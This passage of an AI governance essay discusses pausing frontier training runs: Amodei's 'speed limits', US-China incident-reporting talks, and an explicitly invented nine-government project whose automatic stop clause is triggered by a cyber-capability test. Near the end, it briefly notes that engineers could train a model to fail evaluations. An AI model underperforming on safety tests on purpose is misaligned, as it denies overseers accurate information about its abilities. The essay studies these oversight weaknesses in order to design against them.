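Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants slower progress, but not a halt. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe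 nobody could build AI safely. A joint project could use both speed limits and triggers, since a speed limit applies all the time and a trigger stops one run after a particular finding.

China and the United States have so far agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents".

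By 17 November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase is vague. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.

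The two countries have a notification plan, but no public threshold and no agreed action. A joint project including both seems unlikely, but a smaller group of governments could still adopt a trigger for its own machines.

### An illustration with nine governments

Suppose that nine governments run a joint project with the 100,000 chips of the earlier examples. The project, its test results and the following clause are invented:

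> If the evaluators find that the model can break into the agreed test network in at least 5 of 20 attempts, the run stops. A second team, employed by a different member, has 72 hours to test the model using its own methods. If the second team clears the model, the run resumes 24 hours later unless four members object. Otherwise, the run resumes only when six members vote to resume it.

One Monday morning the evaluators report seven successes. The table compares what happens next with what would happen in a project that needs consensus to stop.

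| Time since the report | With the clause | Under consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | The run's permit expires. The software saves a checkpoint and the chips stop. | The run continues. |
| 1 hour | The system cancels the model's network access and locks its files. | The run continues. |
| 2 hours | All nine governments get the test result. | All nine governments get the test result. |
| 3 hours | The second team starts work on a sealed copy. | Ambassadors arrange a meeting. |
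| 24 hours | Testing continues. | If everyone agrees, the run stops now. Suppose one member objects. |
| 75 hours | The second team also breaks in. | The second team also breaks in. The objector wants more tests. |
| Day 5 | The council meets. Four members vote to resume, so the chips stay off. | The council meets again without agreement. |
| Day 24 | Engineers have added safeguards and the second team has tested them. Seven members vote to resume. | Talks continue. |
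| Day 26 | The run is under way again. | The objector gets a concession and the run finally stops. |

The two consensus outcomes are based on real cases. NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause within 24 hours in 2001, and Hungary held up EU sanctions for 26 days in 2022. The chips would perform another 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 24 hours and 9 × 10²⁵ in 26 days, the latter more than twice as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. With a 26-day delay, the run might finish before the council decided whether to pause it.

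The clause doesn't speed up detection. If the evaluators test a copy every three days and each round takes 20 hours, the model could have the ability for almost four days before anyone reports it. Once the chips can stop in half an hour, more frequent tests would save more time than any further change to the voting rules.

The 24-day stop costs $144 million in rent. By the earlier formula, if a halt prevents a net loss of $1 billion, this one is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above about 13%. Under the error rates assumed for the combined rule in the earlier discussion of AI measurement, the probability of danger is 56% when the second team confirms an alarm.

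If the second team had cleared the model, the run would have been paused for 99 hours, at a cost of about $25 million. A pause is worth that cost if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2.4%, and after a first alarm alone, that chance is 6.6%. Five such false alarms a year would cost about 6% of the annual rent.

Four of the nine members can keep the run stopped, whether a second test comes back clean or the danger is confirmed. After a clean test, the run resumes unless four members object. This default matters because most alarms will be false and governments are slow to respond. After a confirmed danger, the chips stay off unless enough members vote to resume. If resuming required all nine votes, any one government could keep the project idle.

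### What to automate and what to leave to governments

| Response | What a mistaken alarm would cost | Automatic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the project's own run | About $6 million a day | Yes |
| Lock the model's files and cut its network access | Some hours of staff time | Yes |
| Notify the members | Some embarrassment, or a leak | Yes |
| Stop a company's run in a member country | Lost business, lawsuits, compensation | Only for a short time, under national law |
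| Impose sanctions on a country | Lost trade and retaliation | No |
| Use force | Deaths, possibly a war | No |

The first three responses affect only the project's own property and members. Locking the files protects the checkpoint from theft, and the lock could require two custodians from different countries. A notice cannot be taken back, so it should give the test result without explaining how the model broke in.

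Governments can't decide on sanctions or force from model tests alone. A test might show that a model is dangerous, but not which government is responsible, whether that government meant to break a promise, or what would make it stop. Constitutions also limit how far governments can authorize force in advance, and sanctions depend on many countries applying them.

MIRI's draft is unusual in permitting targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence, in an emergency or once other methods have failed. But individual states would decide whether to attack, and the Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions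 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A clause triggering an attack whenever a test score crossed a threshold would be hard to reconcile with that agreement.

### Would the procedure survive its critics?

Rivals outside the project would keep working while its chips were off. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If the project had a seven-month lead, a 24-day stop would use up 11% of it and a 90-day stop 42%. Members could probably accept the first, but would be under great pressure to cut the second short.

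The governments could agree that long pauses, but not short ones, may end early if an outsider passes the same threshold and refuses to stop. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 had a similar clause. One reckless competitor could then restart everyone's work, so it would be better to include rivals in the pause. In one version of the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a single auditor tests models from several developers, and all the developers stop if any model fails. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

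The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes Amodei's plan because a group that leaves out much of the world will struggle with both verification and legitimacy. This is a serious problem for a project meant to make AI safe everywhere, but less of one for a clause meant only to keep nine governments from building something dangerous themselves.

Members might also hide results or hurry to finish before a test. A government that expects military or commercial benefits from the model could pressure the evaluators it employs. Sending every result to all nine members at once and hiring the second team from another country both make this harder. Unannounced tests would give engineers no deadline to beat, whereas visible price limits made Chinese traders rush to sell in 2016. Evaluators would also need to see the training code, since engineers could otherwise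 train a model to fail the tests.

The country that hosts the chips is harder to deal with, because its police could walk in and restart them. Some researchers propose hardware for which each member holds a key, so that any member could stop the chips by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system will be ready. Without one, the other members could only make sure that they detected a secret restart quickly. MIRI's draft gives a government five days to answer an inquiry. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform 17 times as many operations as the draft allows for an entire training run.

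The objection that halted progress piles up applies mostly to long pauses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, methods improve by about 7% in 24 days and by 31% in 90. Over five years under a fixed computing limit, they would improve 243-fold, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as training, which is far more intrusive. A project that pauses for weeks can use less intrusive measures, such as raising its computing limit in small steps after the restart and testing the model at each step.

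Finally, the certifier might stop work needlessly, out of fear or because someone who wants delay has gained control of the office. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related worry about letting the AI industry police itself, noting that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. In the illustration, a nervous evaluator can do little harm because the threshold is a number, the second team reports within three days, and a false alarm costs about $25 million. An evaluator who invented results would need the second team's help to keep the run stopped beyond those three days.

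Somebody must be able to act on dangers that the clause doesn't list, but the risk is greater if the certifier has that power. The members could limit it to 72 hours at a time and two uses a year, and require a written reason. They should worry at least as much about a certifier who never stops anything, because the cost of a needless halt is visible by the next day, while a missed danger may stay hidden for months. Any member could therefore be allowed to demand a second test at its own expense while the run continues.
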